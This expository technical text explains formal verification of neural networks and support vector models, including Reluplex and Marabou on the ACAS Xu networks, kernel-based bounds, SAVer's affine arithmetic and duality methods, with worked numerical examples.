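*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts off case distinctions for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. Some variables are free to move, and the others are calculated from them using the linear equations. When a variable lies outside its bounds, simplex changes its value to bring it back. If the variable is a calculated one, it first swaps roles with a free one, a step known as a pivot. If no free variable can move in a direction that would help, the constraints have no solution.

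Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, the weighted sum $z$ and the output $h$. At first nothing connects them except that $h$ can't be negative. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It uses simplex to bring every variable within its bounds, ignoring the equation $h=\max(0,z)$.
2. It looks for a neuron that violates this equation. If there is none, the current values are a counterexample.
3. It repairs a violation by changing $z$ to match $h$, or $h$ to match $z$. This can push other variables out of bounds, so it returns to step 1.
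4. If it has tried to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into one case with $z\ge0$ and another with $z\le0$.
5. It closes a case when simplex finds no solution there. When every case is closed, the guarantee holds.

The small network shows both outcomes. To refute $y\le0.9$, we can search for an output of at least 0.95, which avoids the strict inequality $y>0.9$. The search starts with both inputs at 0, so that $z_1=0$, $z_2=-1$ and $h_1=h_2=y=0$. The output is too low, so simplex raises $h_1$ to 0.95. Now $h_1$ doesn't match $z_1$, so Reluplex raises $z_1$ to 0.95 by raising $x_1$ to 0.95. This changes $z_2$ to −0.05, which agrees with $h_2=0$. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found the counterexample $(0.95,0)$ without having to decide which neurons were active.

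In a search for $y\ge1.25$, simplex raises $h_1$ to 1.25, but $z_1$ can't exceed 1, so $h_1$ must return to 1 and $h_2$ must contribute the remaining 0.25. At $(1,0)$, however, $z_2$ is 0. Raising $x_2$ to 0.25 makes $z_2$ match $h_2$, but it also lowers $z_1$ to 0.75, so $h_1$ is now too high. Each repair moves the 0.25 mismatch from one neuron to the other.

After five attempts, Reluplex splits on the first neuron. If this neuron is inactive, $y=h_2\le1$ and the guarantee holds. If it is active, the same problem recurs until Reluplex also splits on the second neuron. The output is then either $2x_1-1$ or $x_1-x_2$. Neither exceeds 1, so the guarantee holds in all three cases.

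In a large network, splitting on one neuron often fixes the states of many others, because fixing its state tightens the bounds on other variables. In their experiments on networks with 300 neurons, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed the states of all the rest. Thirty nested splits can still produce about a billion cases, but that is far fewer than the 2^300 cases that 300 splits would allow.

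Like a SAT solver, Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the splits responsible, so it can undo several splits at once.

### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, which means no turn is necessary, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier version looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that replaced the table take up less than 3 megabytes, with one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

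Each network has five inputs: the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ of the two aircraft. The network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. Its five outputs are scores, one per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

The first of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is an ordinary output limit. If the intruder is far away and much slower than one's own aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500:

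$$\forall x\;\big((\rho\ge55947.691\;\wedge\;v_{\text{own}}\ge1145\;\wedge\;v_{\text{int}}\le60)\rightarrow y_{\text{clear}}\le1500\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for all five inputs. Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second, so the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away. Most of the other properties concern which advisory has the lowest score. These are some of the results from 2017:

| Property | Result | Total time (hours) | Splits |
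|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 | 372,903 |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | proved for 42 networks | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, moving away: never "clear" | proved for 42 networks | 3.5 | 23,940 |
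| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on 1 network | – | – |
| 8. Same, after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | false for 1 network | 11 | 116,697 |

Katz and colleagues later judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network. They used floating-point arithmetic for speed and say that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness.

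Reluplex took 2.7 hours on average to prove property 1 but only five minutes to prove property 4, which covers a much smaller region, with the intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead. It didn't finish on property 7, which allows every direction and heading. These properties also differ in other ways, so robustness checks on a single network give a cleaner comparison. For one of the chosen inputs, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same when each coordinate changes by up to 0.01. It took 221 seconds for changes of up to 0.025, 1,331 seconds for 0.05 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. Making the box ten times as wide in each direction therefore multiplied the time by more than 2,400, probably because a wider box leaves more neurons undecided.

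Before these tests, Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries that each had a solution. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Within four hours, two SMT solvers solved two queries each and two others solved none. The mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three within about a second and timed out on the rest.

The comparison with Gurobi put mixed-integer programming at a disadvantage, because the encoding used one very large constant instead of tight values of $l$ and $u$. Tjeng and colleagues used tight bounds to find the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted digit, and reported times two to three orders of magnitude shorter than Reluplex's. They took Reluplex's times from another paper, so some of the difference may come from the hardware.

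The ACAS Xu networks are still a standard benchmark. According to Ladner and colleagues, the time limits for a benchmark's queries may total at most six hours. Checking the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 queries, which allows 116 seconds per query. In 2017 a typical proof of property 1 would have far exceeded that limit. Part of the progress since then comes from faster machines, as most teams in the 2026 competition ran their tools on graphics processors.

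### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but its developers have since replaced much of the original algorithm, as *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes. Reluplex repairs one neuron at a time, which can move an error elsewhere, as in the search for $y\ge1.25$. Marabou's default procedure, DeepSoI, instead adds up the violations of all the ReLU equations and tries to reduce the total. If it has to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest estimated effect on this total.

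Splitting itself now takes less computation. Simplex works on a table of equations, and adding an equation means recalculating the whole table. Marabou therefore introduces the necessary variables at the start. For a ReLU, one such variable is $s=h-z$, which is never negative. Setting the upper limit of $s$ to 0 makes the neuron active, and setting the upper limit of $h$ to 0 makes it inactive, so neither case needs a new equation. Wu and colleagues estimate that this more than halves the running time of the simplex part.

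Reluplex treated a network as a collection of equations and derived new bounds from them one at a time. Marabou also reconstructs the layers, and after every split it passes the new bounds through the whole network. It can divide a query among several processors, and for networks with at most ten inputs it does so by splitting the input box. It can also pass a query to Gurobi, because some queries that are slow for one method are quick for the other.

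Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version of Marabou on 428 of 745 queries, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median memory use was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version.

Marabou can also record a proof that another program can check. The proof is a tree of cases, and each closed case comes with a list of multipliers. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up gives an impossible inequality, so a checker only needs to repeat this arithmetic. In the small network, when only the first neuron is active, $y=x_1-x_2$. Adding $x_1\le1$ and $-x_2\le0$ gives $y\le1$, which contradicts $y\ge1.25$.

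Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. The proofs contain more than 1.46 million closed cases in total, an average of about 13,000 per proof. Marabou's checker confirmed over 99.99% of these cases, and a separate SMT solver confirmed the rest.

Current verifiers still use both exact methods. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which combines the conflict analysis of SAT solvers with a theory solver for neural networks, came second in the 2025 competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

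## Support vector regressors: turning the kernel sum into constraints

A trained support vector regressor has no neurons that switch on and off. It outputs a weighted sum of kernel values, so a verifier can give each kernel value a variable of its own:

$$k_i=k(x_i,x)\ \text{ for each support vector } x_i,\qquad y=\sum_i\beta_i k_i+b$$

The equation for $y$ is linear whatever the kernel, so any difficulty comes from the equations for the $k_i$.

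### Linear kernels

With a linear kernel the sum collapses into $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, where $w=\sum_i\beta_i x_i$. A thousand support vectors in five dimensions reduce to five weights and a constant. If the precondition is a box with centre $c$ and half-width $r_j$ in coordinate $j$, the exact output range is

$$w\cdot c+b\;\pm\;\sum_j|w_j|\,r_j$$

The same sum gives a robustness bound that holds from any starting point. If no input changes by more than $\delta$, the output changes by at most $\delta\sum_j|w_j|$.

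It is important to combine the terms of the sum before calculating any bounds, because bounding them separately can give too wide a range. For example, with a linear kernel, support vectors at 1 and 3, coefficients 1 and −1, and $b=0$, the kernel values are $x$ and $3x$. For $x$ from 0 to 1, these lie between 0 and 1 and between 0 and 3, so interval arithmetic puts their difference between −3 and 1. The difference simplifies to $-2x$, which lies between −2 and 0.

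### Polynomial kernels

For the kernel $(x\cdot x'+r)^q$, the constraints become

$$s_i=x_i\cdot x+r,\qquad k_i=s_i^{\,q},\qquad y=\sum_i\beta_i k_i+b$$

By Tarski's theorem, a solver can in principle decide them exactly. Consider one input between 0 and 2, the kernel $(uv+1)^2$, support vectors at 1 and −2 with coefficients 1 and −1, and $b=0$. To prove that $y\le4$, the solver must show that the following has no solution:

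$$0\le x\le2\;\wedge\;k_1=(x+1)^2\;\wedge\;k_2=(1-2x)^2\;\wedge\;y=k_1-k_2\;\wedge\;y>4$$

Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of $y$ here. It places $k_1$ between 1 and 9 and $k_2$ between 0 and 9, which gives an upper bound of 9 for $y$. Multiplying out gives $y=6x-3x^2$, which raises the bound to 12. Completing the square gives $y=3-3(x-1)^2$, for which interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0 to 3. This form avoids the overestimate because $x$ occurs only once, and interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent.

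Multiplying out still has the advantage of merging all the support vectors into a single polynomial. With 10 inputs and degree 3, this polynomial has at most 286 coefficients, regardless of the number of support vectors. With 100 inputs at the same degree, it can have 176,851, so merging them may no longer be worthwhile.

### Gaussian kernels: a bound from the coefficients

Each Gaussian kernel value lies between 0 and 1, which gives an immediate bound on the output:

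$$b+\sum_{\beta_i<0}\beta_i\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;b+\sum_{\beta_i>0}\beta_i$$

Training makes the coefficients sum to zero, so the two sums have the same size $S$ and the output lies in the range $b\pm S$ for every real input. Linear and polynomial kernels give no comparable range, because their outputs usually grow without limit as the inputs grow.

The bound is usually far too loose to be useful. For the output to approach $b+S$, the input would have to be close to every support vector with a positive coefficient and far from every one with a negative coefficient. Suppose a regressor has 100 positive coefficients that average 5. Then $S=500$, even if every label in the training data was between 0 and 1. More training data usually means more support vectors, so $S$ tends to grow while the outputs stay in about the same range.

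A precondition helps. Let $d_i$ be the distance from support vector $x_i$ to the nearest point of the input box, and $D_i$ the distance to the farthest. Then

$$e^{-\gamma D_i^2}\;\le\;k(x_i,x)\;\le\;e^{-\gamma d_i^2}$$

Both distances are easy to compute. For the nearest point, move each coordinate of $x_i$ that lies outside the box to the closer bound. For the farthest, take the more distant bound in every coordinate. These limits are exact for each kernel value, because each input coordinate occurs only once in the squared distance. For an upper bound on the output, one then combines the largest kernel values for positive coefficients with the smallest for negative ones:

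$$f(x)\;\le\;b+\sum_{\beta_i>0}\beta_i\,e^{-\gamma d_i^2}+\sum_{\beta_i<0}\beta_i\,e^{-\gamma D_i^2}$$

All the remaining looseness comes from this addition, since different kernel values may reach their limits at different inputs.

### A worked example

Take one input between 0 and 2, the kernel $\exp(-(u-v)^2)$, support vectors at 0 and 2 with coefficient 1, another at 10 with coefficient −2, and $b=0$:

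$$f(x)=e^{-x^2}+e^{-(x-2)^2}-2e^{-(x-10)^2}$$

We want to prove that $f(x)\le1.2$. The support vector at 10 makes the coefficients sum to zero but hardly affects the output. It is at least 8 away from every permitted input, so its kernel value is at most $e^{-64}$, or about $10^{-28}$. Since its coefficient is negative, dropping the term can only raise the output, so any upper bound proved without it also holds for $f$.

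Over the whole range, the other two kernel values can each reach 1, so the upper bound is 2. That is too high, so we split the range in half and then in half again:

| Inputs | $e^{-x^2}$ at most | $e^{-(x-2)^2}$ at most | Output at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 1.368 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.368 | 1 | 1.368 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.105 | 1.105 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.779 | 0.368 | 1.147 |
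| 1 to 1.5 | 0.368 | 0.779 | 1.147 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.105 | 1 | 1.105 |

The four quarters cover the range, and the output cannot exceed 1.147 in any of them, so the guarantee holds. The true maximum is about 1.02, near $x=0.04$ and $x=1.96$. Splitting the range into eight pieces would lower the bound to 1.047.

An SMT solver can do the same work if each piece becomes an implication, with its limits rounded outwards:

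$$0.5\le x\le1\;\rightarrow\;(0.367\le k_1\le0.779\;\wedge\;0.105\le k_2\le0.368)$$

These constraints are linear, but they also allow values that the regressor cannot produce. With only two pieces, the solver could return $x=0.5$, $k_1=1$ and $k_2=0.368$ as a violation of the limit. The real output at 0.5 is 0.884, so this counterexample is spurious and the range needs to be split again.

### How the number of pieces grows

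Splitting each of $n$ inputs into four parts gives $4^n$ boxes, which is 4,096 for six inputs, about a million for ten and about a trillion for twenty. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Policies for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) mentions the same difficulty for control systems, where analysts split the set of starting states to get tighter bounds.

Four parts per input may not be enough, either. As an input moves, a Gaussian kernel value changes by at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/e}$ per unit of distance. On a cube with side $h$, whose diagonal is $h\sqrt n$, the upper bound therefore exceeds the true maximum by at most

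$$h\,\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{e}}\;\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

If the real output stays at least $m$ below its limit, the proof will succeed once this quantity is smaller than $m$. The required number of parts per input therefore grows with $\sqrt n$, the size of the coefficients and $\sqrt\gamma$. Choosing a large $\gamma$ or $C$ to fit the training data closely may make the regressor harder to verify.

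The estimate is pessimistic because a verifier can stop splitting a box as soon as its bound is good enough. Boxes far from every support vector need little splitting, since the output there is close to $b$. The verifier can also compute a tighter bound on each box, for example with affine forms or Lagrangian duality. Liu and Gu (2023) used duality because they thought the existing verification method often performed poorly on nonlinear kernels.

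### Giving the exponentials to a solver

Some solvers accept the Gaussian kernel directly. Written out, the squared distances seem to need a quadratic equation for every support vector, but one is enough for the whole model. Put $q=\|x\|^2$. Then

$$z_i=q-2\,x_i\cdot x+\|x_i\|^2,\qquad k_i=e^{-\gamma z_i}$$

and each squared distance $z_i$ is linear in $x$ and $q$. What remains is one exponential per support vector.

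*Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions* describes one way to handle the exponentials. The solver first treats the exponential as an unknown function. Whenever a candidate solution gives this function an impossible value, the solver adds linear constraints that exclude the candidate. Suppose $\gamma=1$, $z$ lies between 0 and 1, and the candidate has $z=0.25$ and $k=1$. The curve $e^{-z}$ bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Adding $k\le1-0.632z$ limits $k$ to 0.842 at $z=0.25$, where the true value is 0.779. The solver adds further lines only where the search needs tighter bounds. Still, general-purpose solvers settled very few of the queries about logistic networks, which also contain exponentials, and a regressor can easily have hundreds of Gaussian terms.

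### Leofante and Tacchella's proofs during active learning

In 2016 Leofante and Tacchella applied SMT to support vector regressors in machines that learn from physical experiments. Each measurement in these experiments takes time and money, so the algorithm uses active learning to choose the inputs whose labels would improve the model most. Some measurements can also cause damage, and *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* gives combustion engines and gas turbines as examples of systems with regions the experimenter must avoid.

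In active learning, the solver has to prove again that the predictions stay bounded for all permitted inputs whenever a new label changes the model. Leofante and Tacchella report that their approach was feasible in experiments, and compare the results with those of Gaussian processes.

The paper attracted little attention. The University of Genoa's repository lists four Scopus citations. When Urban and Miné reviewed the field in 2021, they knew of only one verification method for support vector machines, which Ranzato and Zanella presented in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019).

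### What a Gaussian process bounds

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. Before any data arrive, it assigns a joint normal distribution to the function's values, and the kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The training data then narrow this down to a normal distribution at each input, with mean $m(x)$ and standard deviation $s(x)$. In the usual case, where the mean is zero before any data arrive, $m(x)$ has the same form as a support vector regressor without the constant:

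$$m(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)$$

A single training example shows how this differs from a proof. Suppose the value at $x=0$ is exactly 1 and the kernel is $e^{-(u-v)^2}$. Then

$$m(x)=e^{-x^2},\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{1-e^{-2x^2}}$$

For $x$ between 0 and 2, the prediction $m(x)$ provably lies between 0.018 and 1. At $x=1$ the prediction is 0.368 and the standard deviation is 0.930, so the band that should contain the true value with probability 95% runs from −1.45 to 2.19. The band is wider because it reflects uncertainty about the unknown function, which is still large after one example. The proved range bounds only the model's output, so the true value at $x=1$ could lie far outside it.

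A controller that sends the model's predictions straight to a motor needs a proved bound on them. That bound isn't enough to decide whether the next experiment is safe, because it covers only the model's predictions and not the real system.

The 95% also depends on the assumptions behind the Gaussian process, and it applies to each input separately, so the chance that the true function leaves the band somewhere is higher than 5%. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression* (2026) similarly criticises Gaussian processes for using restrictive model classes and giving only probabilistic guarantees.

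In *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) fit Gaussian processes to noisy measurements of a system whose law of motion is unknown, and derive probabilistic bounds on the error. They then divide the system's states into finitely many regions and calculate bounds on the probability that the system meets its specification. The verification step is rigorous, but it assumes that the law of motion belongs to a class of functions built from the kernel. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption mild because, for a Gaussian kernel, the class contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. But the law of motion must itself belong to the class, which excludes continuous functions such as $|x|$ because every function in the Gaussian kernel's class is infinitely smooth.

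Support vector regression also has probabilistic guarantees. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) studies a version that predicts an interval for each label. It evaluates the probability that the predictor makes a mistake when an adversary interferes, given training examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Like the Gaussian band, this guarantee concerns the true labels and allows some failures.

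### A prosthetic hand

Some people control a prosthetic hand through forearm sensors that measure muscle activity. A regressor translates the signals into commands, with 0 for an open hand and 1 for full closure. *Improving Reliability of Myocontrol Using Formal Verification* (Guidotti, Leofante et al., 2019) addresses a dangerous flaw in these controllers. When a user tenses the muscles harder than during training, perhaps to steady a slipping object, the predicted grip can weaken and the hand may drop it. Gaussian-kernel regressors are prone to this because their output approaches $b$ far from the training data.

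The controller was a close relative of a support vector regressor. It used ridge regression, which penalises squared errors, on $D$ cosines with random frequencies $\omega_i$ and shifts $\theta_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}w_i\,\sqrt2\cos(\omega_i\cdot x+\theta_i)$$

A sum of enough cosines can approximate a regressor with a Gaussian kernel. The sum has no support vectors, so its size doesn't grow with the training data.

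The bracelet had eight sensors, and four parts per input would already have meant 65,536 boxes. Guidotti and colleagues avoided this by checking a line instead of a box. Let $r$ be the average signal at rest and $g$ the average signal during a grasp. They assumed that a stronger grasp moves the signal further along the line from $r$ through $g$, and required

$$\forall t\;\big(t\ge1\rightarrow f(r+t\,(g-r))\ge1\big)$$

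The only unknown is now $t$. They gave the negation to dReal, a δ-decision solver. If dReal found a value of $t$ at which the grip might be too weak, their program generated artificial training examples around that point, labelled them with a stronger grip, retrained the model and checked it again. They say the final guarantee holds "within the approximation defined by δ", which is more cautious than necessary because an "unsat" answer proves the original formula.

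Their simpler alternative tested values of $t$ spaced 0.001 apart and repaired any failures in the same way. They rightly say that this gives no guarantee, but a slope bound would turn it into a proof. Along the line, $f$ changes by at most

$$L=\sqrt2\,\sum_i|w_i|\,|\omega_i\cdot(g-r)|$$

per unit of $t$. Every $t$ in the tested range lies within 0.0005 of a tested value. If all the tested outputs are at least $1+0.0005L$, the output can't fall below 1 anywhere in that range.

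Eighteen people without limb loss tried the controllers on a virtual hand. In the first experiment, with six participants, repair made no significant difference to the success rate. In the second, Guidotti and colleagues multiplied the predicted grip by 0.75, which made the twelve participants tense their muscles harder. The success rate was 14.6% with the original controller, 46.5% after repair with dReal and 45.8% after repair by dense testing. Repair took about 17 seconds on average with dReal and 14 seconds with dense testing. The formal guarantee therefore brought no measurable benefit over dense testing in use, though a short trial on a virtual hand would be unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

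The guarantee also covers only the line. Guidotti and colleagues expect fatigue and extreme wrist positions to push the signals off it. They argue, plausibly, that a smooth model should behave similarly nearby, but they didn't prove how far from the line this holds. Checking a region around the line would bring back the other dimensions, and they expect the solver's running time to increase dramatically on harder problems.

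In *Repairing Learned Controllers with Convex Optimization*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2019) also looked for a repair that needs no new training data. For a fixed input the cosines are constants, so the output is linear in the weights. Requiring a strong enough grip at each faulty point is then a linear constraint on the weights, and a linear program can find a small change that satisfies all of these constraints. With 300 cosines, the mean squared error on the training data rose from 0.0005 to 0.0012, averaged over 18 datasets, and the repair took about three minutes. With only 10 cosines, the error rose from 0.014 to 0.437, because it was hard to correct one point without disturbing others when there were so few weights to adjust.

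The paper claims its controller is "mathematically guaranteed to be safe", but its safety check tests only evenly spaced points along the line. The linear program guarantees the output at the points it includes, and the procedure guarantees nothing between samples. The repair also failed in some tests, although the text describes every test as successful. When the linear program used only one in 100 training examples and the model had 200 or more cosines, numerical problems made the program fail on all 18 datasets.

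## Support vector models: tighter bounds from affine forms and duality

Interval bounds treat each kernel value as if it had an input of its own. Take again the regressor

$$f(x)=e^{-x^2}+e^{-(x-2)^2}-2e^{-(x-10)^2}$$

for $x$ from 0.5 to 1.5, where the last term is negligible. Each of the other two terms lies between 0.105 and 0.779, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0.211 and 1.558. The real output lies between 0.736 and 0.884. Splitting the range would narrow the gap but multiply the number of boxes, so a better bound on each box can save a great deal of work.

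### Affine forms

An affine form writes a quantity as a constant plus multiples of symbols $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$, each of which stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. An input coordinate that runs from $l$ to $u$ becomes

$$x_j=\frac{l+u}2+\frac{u-l}2\,\varepsilon_j$$

Everything calculated from this coordinate contains the same $\varepsilon_j$, which records that the kernel values share an input.

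Affine arithmetic computes sums and constant multiples exactly. In the earlier example with a linear kernel, the kernel values $x$ and $3x$ become $0.5+0.5\varepsilon$ and $1.5+1.5\varepsilon$ for $x$ from 0 to 1. Their difference is $-1-\varepsilon$, which gives the true range, −2 to 0, without first simplifying $x-3x$ to $-2x$.

Squares and exponentials, like logistic neurons, need a straight line and an error term.

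### A Gaussian kernel, step by step

Ranzato and Zanella built a verifier on this idea, SAVer ("SVM Abstract Verifier"), and describe it in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*. For a Gaussian kernel, SAVer works through the formula from the innermost operation outward.

1. **The distance.** In coordinate $j$, the difference between the input and a support vector has the form $d_j+r_j\varepsilon_j$. Its square is $d_j^2+2d_jr_j\varepsilon_j+r_j^2\varepsilon_j^2$. The last term lies between 0 and $r_j^2$, so SAVer replaces it with $r_j^2/2$ and an error of up to $r_j^2/2$.
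2. **The exponential.** SAVer replaces the curve with a line over the range of possible distances. The wider that range, the larger the error.
3. **The weighted sum.** Multiples of the same $\varepsilon_j$ add up or cancel exactly. The errors from the first two steps can only add up, each multiplied by the size of its coefficient.

In the example, $x=1+0.5\varepsilon$, and the squared distances are

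$$x^2=1.125+\varepsilon\pm0.125,\qquad (x-2)^2=1.125-\varepsilon\pm0.125$$

Each form allows values from 0 to 2.25, although neither squared distance is ever below 0.25. On that range $e^{-z}$ differs from the line $0.882-0.398z$ by at most 0.118. Substituting gives

$$e^{-x^2}=0.435-0.398\,\varepsilon\pm0.168,\qquad e^{-(x-2)^2}=0.435+0.398\,\varepsilon\pm0.168$$

The multiples of $\varepsilon$ cancel in the sum, which leaves an output between 0.53 and 1.21. This range is about half as wide as the interval bound but still much wider than the true range. About 70% of the remaining error comes from the exponential. With a single input, one can also enclose $e^{-x^2}$ directly between two parallel lines, which gives an output between 0.730 and 0.884, almost the exact range. SAVer's separate steps give looser bounds, but they work for any number of inputs.

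On a wide box, the affine bound can be looser than the interval bound. For $x$ from 0 to 2, the same steps give −0.41 to 3.28, while interval arithmetic gives 0.04 to 2. SAVer therefore calculates both and keeps the tighter limit at each end.

A straightforward use of affine forms would also add at least one error symbol per support vector. SAVer merges these into a single error term. For a Gaussian kernel, this loses no precision because each error enters the final sum only once. The running time then grows linearly with the number of support vectors and slightly faster than linearly with the number of inputs.

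Two of the paper's printed examples contain slips in the error terms. One compares the two kinds of bound on

$$(1+2x_1-x_2)^2-\tfrac14(2+x_1+x_2)^2$$

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The affine range is printed as −6 to 14, but the function equals 15 at $(1,-1)$. The calculation subtracts one error term from the other where it should add them, and the correct range is −7 to 15. The other example is a classifier with four support vectors, whose output must stay positive. Interval arithmetic gives −9.2 to 12.7, which settles nothing, and the printed affine range starts at 0.20. That figure takes the smallest value of each squared error at a corner of the box, when the true minimum, zero, lies inside. The corrected lower limit is about 0.13, so the proof still succeeds.

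### What SAVer proved in 2019

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on support vector machines that classify 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained the machines with linear, polynomial (degrees 2, 3 and 9) and Gaussian kernels, on between 1,000 and 60,000 images. They then used SAVer to try to prove, for each correctly classified test image, that changing every pixel by up to $\delta$, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not change the predicted class.

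The Gaussian kernel gave the highest proved fractions. Zanella's short summary of the work, also called *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, lists them for the digits:

| Largest change per pixel, $\delta$ | Images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.03 | 99.2% |
| 0.05 | 93.6% |
| 0.06 | 82.2% |
| 0.08 | 48.0% |
| 0.10 | 16.4% |

Each image took about 0.42 seconds whatever the value of $\delta$, because SAVer makes one pass through the formula and never splits the box.

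The steep fall after 0.05 doesn't show that the classifier becomes fragile there. SAVer's answer for the other images is "don't know", and its own errors grow quickly with $\delta$. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the error in the squared distance. With 784 pixels, that error can reach 0.98 at $\delta=0.05$ and 3.92 at $\delta=0.1$, before multiplication by $\gamma$. (It is smaller for images with many black pixels, which can only become brighter.)

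SAVer proved fewer images robust when the classifier was trained on more examples, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. But more training examples usually mean more support vectors, which add error terms to the sum, so some of the decline may come from imprecision in the verifier.

Ranzato and Zanella also compared SAVer's results with those of DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks, on the first 100 digits. At $\delta=0.03$, SAVer proved all the images robust for the Gaussian kernel. DeepPoly proved about 10% robust for an ordinarily trained network and 80% for one trained to resist attacks, according to figures they read off published charts. The two tools checked different models, so SAVer's higher percentage could reflect a more robust model, a tighter verifier, or both.

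### Bounds from Lagrangian duality

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) treats verification as an optimisation problem. To prove $f(x)\le t$ for a regressor, one would find the largest output over the box and compare it with $t$. Finding this maximum exactly is hard in general, but duality gives an upper bound on it.

The example shows how. Give each of the two kernel terms its own copy of the input, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and require $v_1=v_2$. Dropping this requirement would bring back the interval bound. Duality drops it too, but adds a multiple of the difference $v_1-v_2$ to the output:

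$$U(\mu)=\max_{v_1}\big(e^{-v_1^2}+\mu v_1\big)+\max_{v_2}\big(e^{-(v_2-2)^2}-\mu v_2\big)$$

Both copies range from 0.5 to 1.5, and $\mu$ is called a multiplier. For an actual input the copies are equal, so the added terms cancel and the expression equals the output. The two maxima together cover all pairs of copies, including the equal ones, so $U(\mu)$ is at least as large as every actual output.

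Any multiplier $\mu$ gives a sound bound because this argument does not depend on its value. The bound is the sum of two maxima, each easy to calculate because it involves only one unknown. With $\mu=0$, the bound is 1.558, the same as from interval arithmetic. With $\mu=0.6734$, the two maxima are 1.1155 and −0.2313, and their sum, 0.8842, is the true maximum. With $\mu=-0.6734$, the bound is 2.231, which is valid but looser than the interval bound.

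The search for a good multiplier can start at $\mu=0$, where the best copies are $v_1=0.5$ and $v_2=1.5$. Since $v_1-v_2$ is negative, raising $\mu$ lowers the bound. The subgradient method repeats such steps. The search can stop as soon as the bound is good enough, without finding the best multiplier. If even the best multiplier gives too loose a bound, the check is inconclusive.

SDVer, a program by Liu and colleagues, does this for a whole support vector machine. It first rewrites the model as a network. For a Gaussian kernel, one layer squares the difference between the input and every support vector in each coordinate. The next layer sums the squares for each support vector and applies the exponential. SDVer then attaches a multiplier to every equation in the network, which splits the optimisation into many small problems. With 784 pixels and 1,000 support vectors, the first layer computes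 784,000 squares. Liu and colleagues allowed the search up to 10,350,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on two-class classifiers, using 100 test images for each of four pairs: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. For linear kernels the two programs proved the same fraction of images robust, as expected, because SAVer's bounds are already exact there. For polynomial kernels SDVer proved as many or slightly more. For Gaussian kernels it proved more on all four pairs, and Liu and colleagues call the improvement on the first three significant. They give the fractions only in charts, where one percentage point represents a single image. They also acknowledge that SDVer is no faster.

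### From classifiers to regressors

Neither program was tested on a regressor, but most of the method needs no change. A support vector regressor outputs a weighted sum of kernel values plus a constant, and a two-class support vector machine computes the same kind of sum but outputs only its sign. Any bound on the sum therefore applies to both, and for a regressor one compares it with the permitted limits instead of with zero.

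Regressors don't vote, so verifying them avoids a loss of information that occurs with SAVer's classifiers. To distinguish ten digits, these classifiers make 45 pairwise comparisons and predict the class with the most wins. Verifying the vote loses information even when the result of every comparison is computed exactly. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two inputs. Class 1 wins with three votes at both inputs but loses a different comparison at each. A verifier that analyzes each comparison separately can guarantee class 1 only two votes and must allow class 5 up to four, so it can't prove that class 1 always wins.

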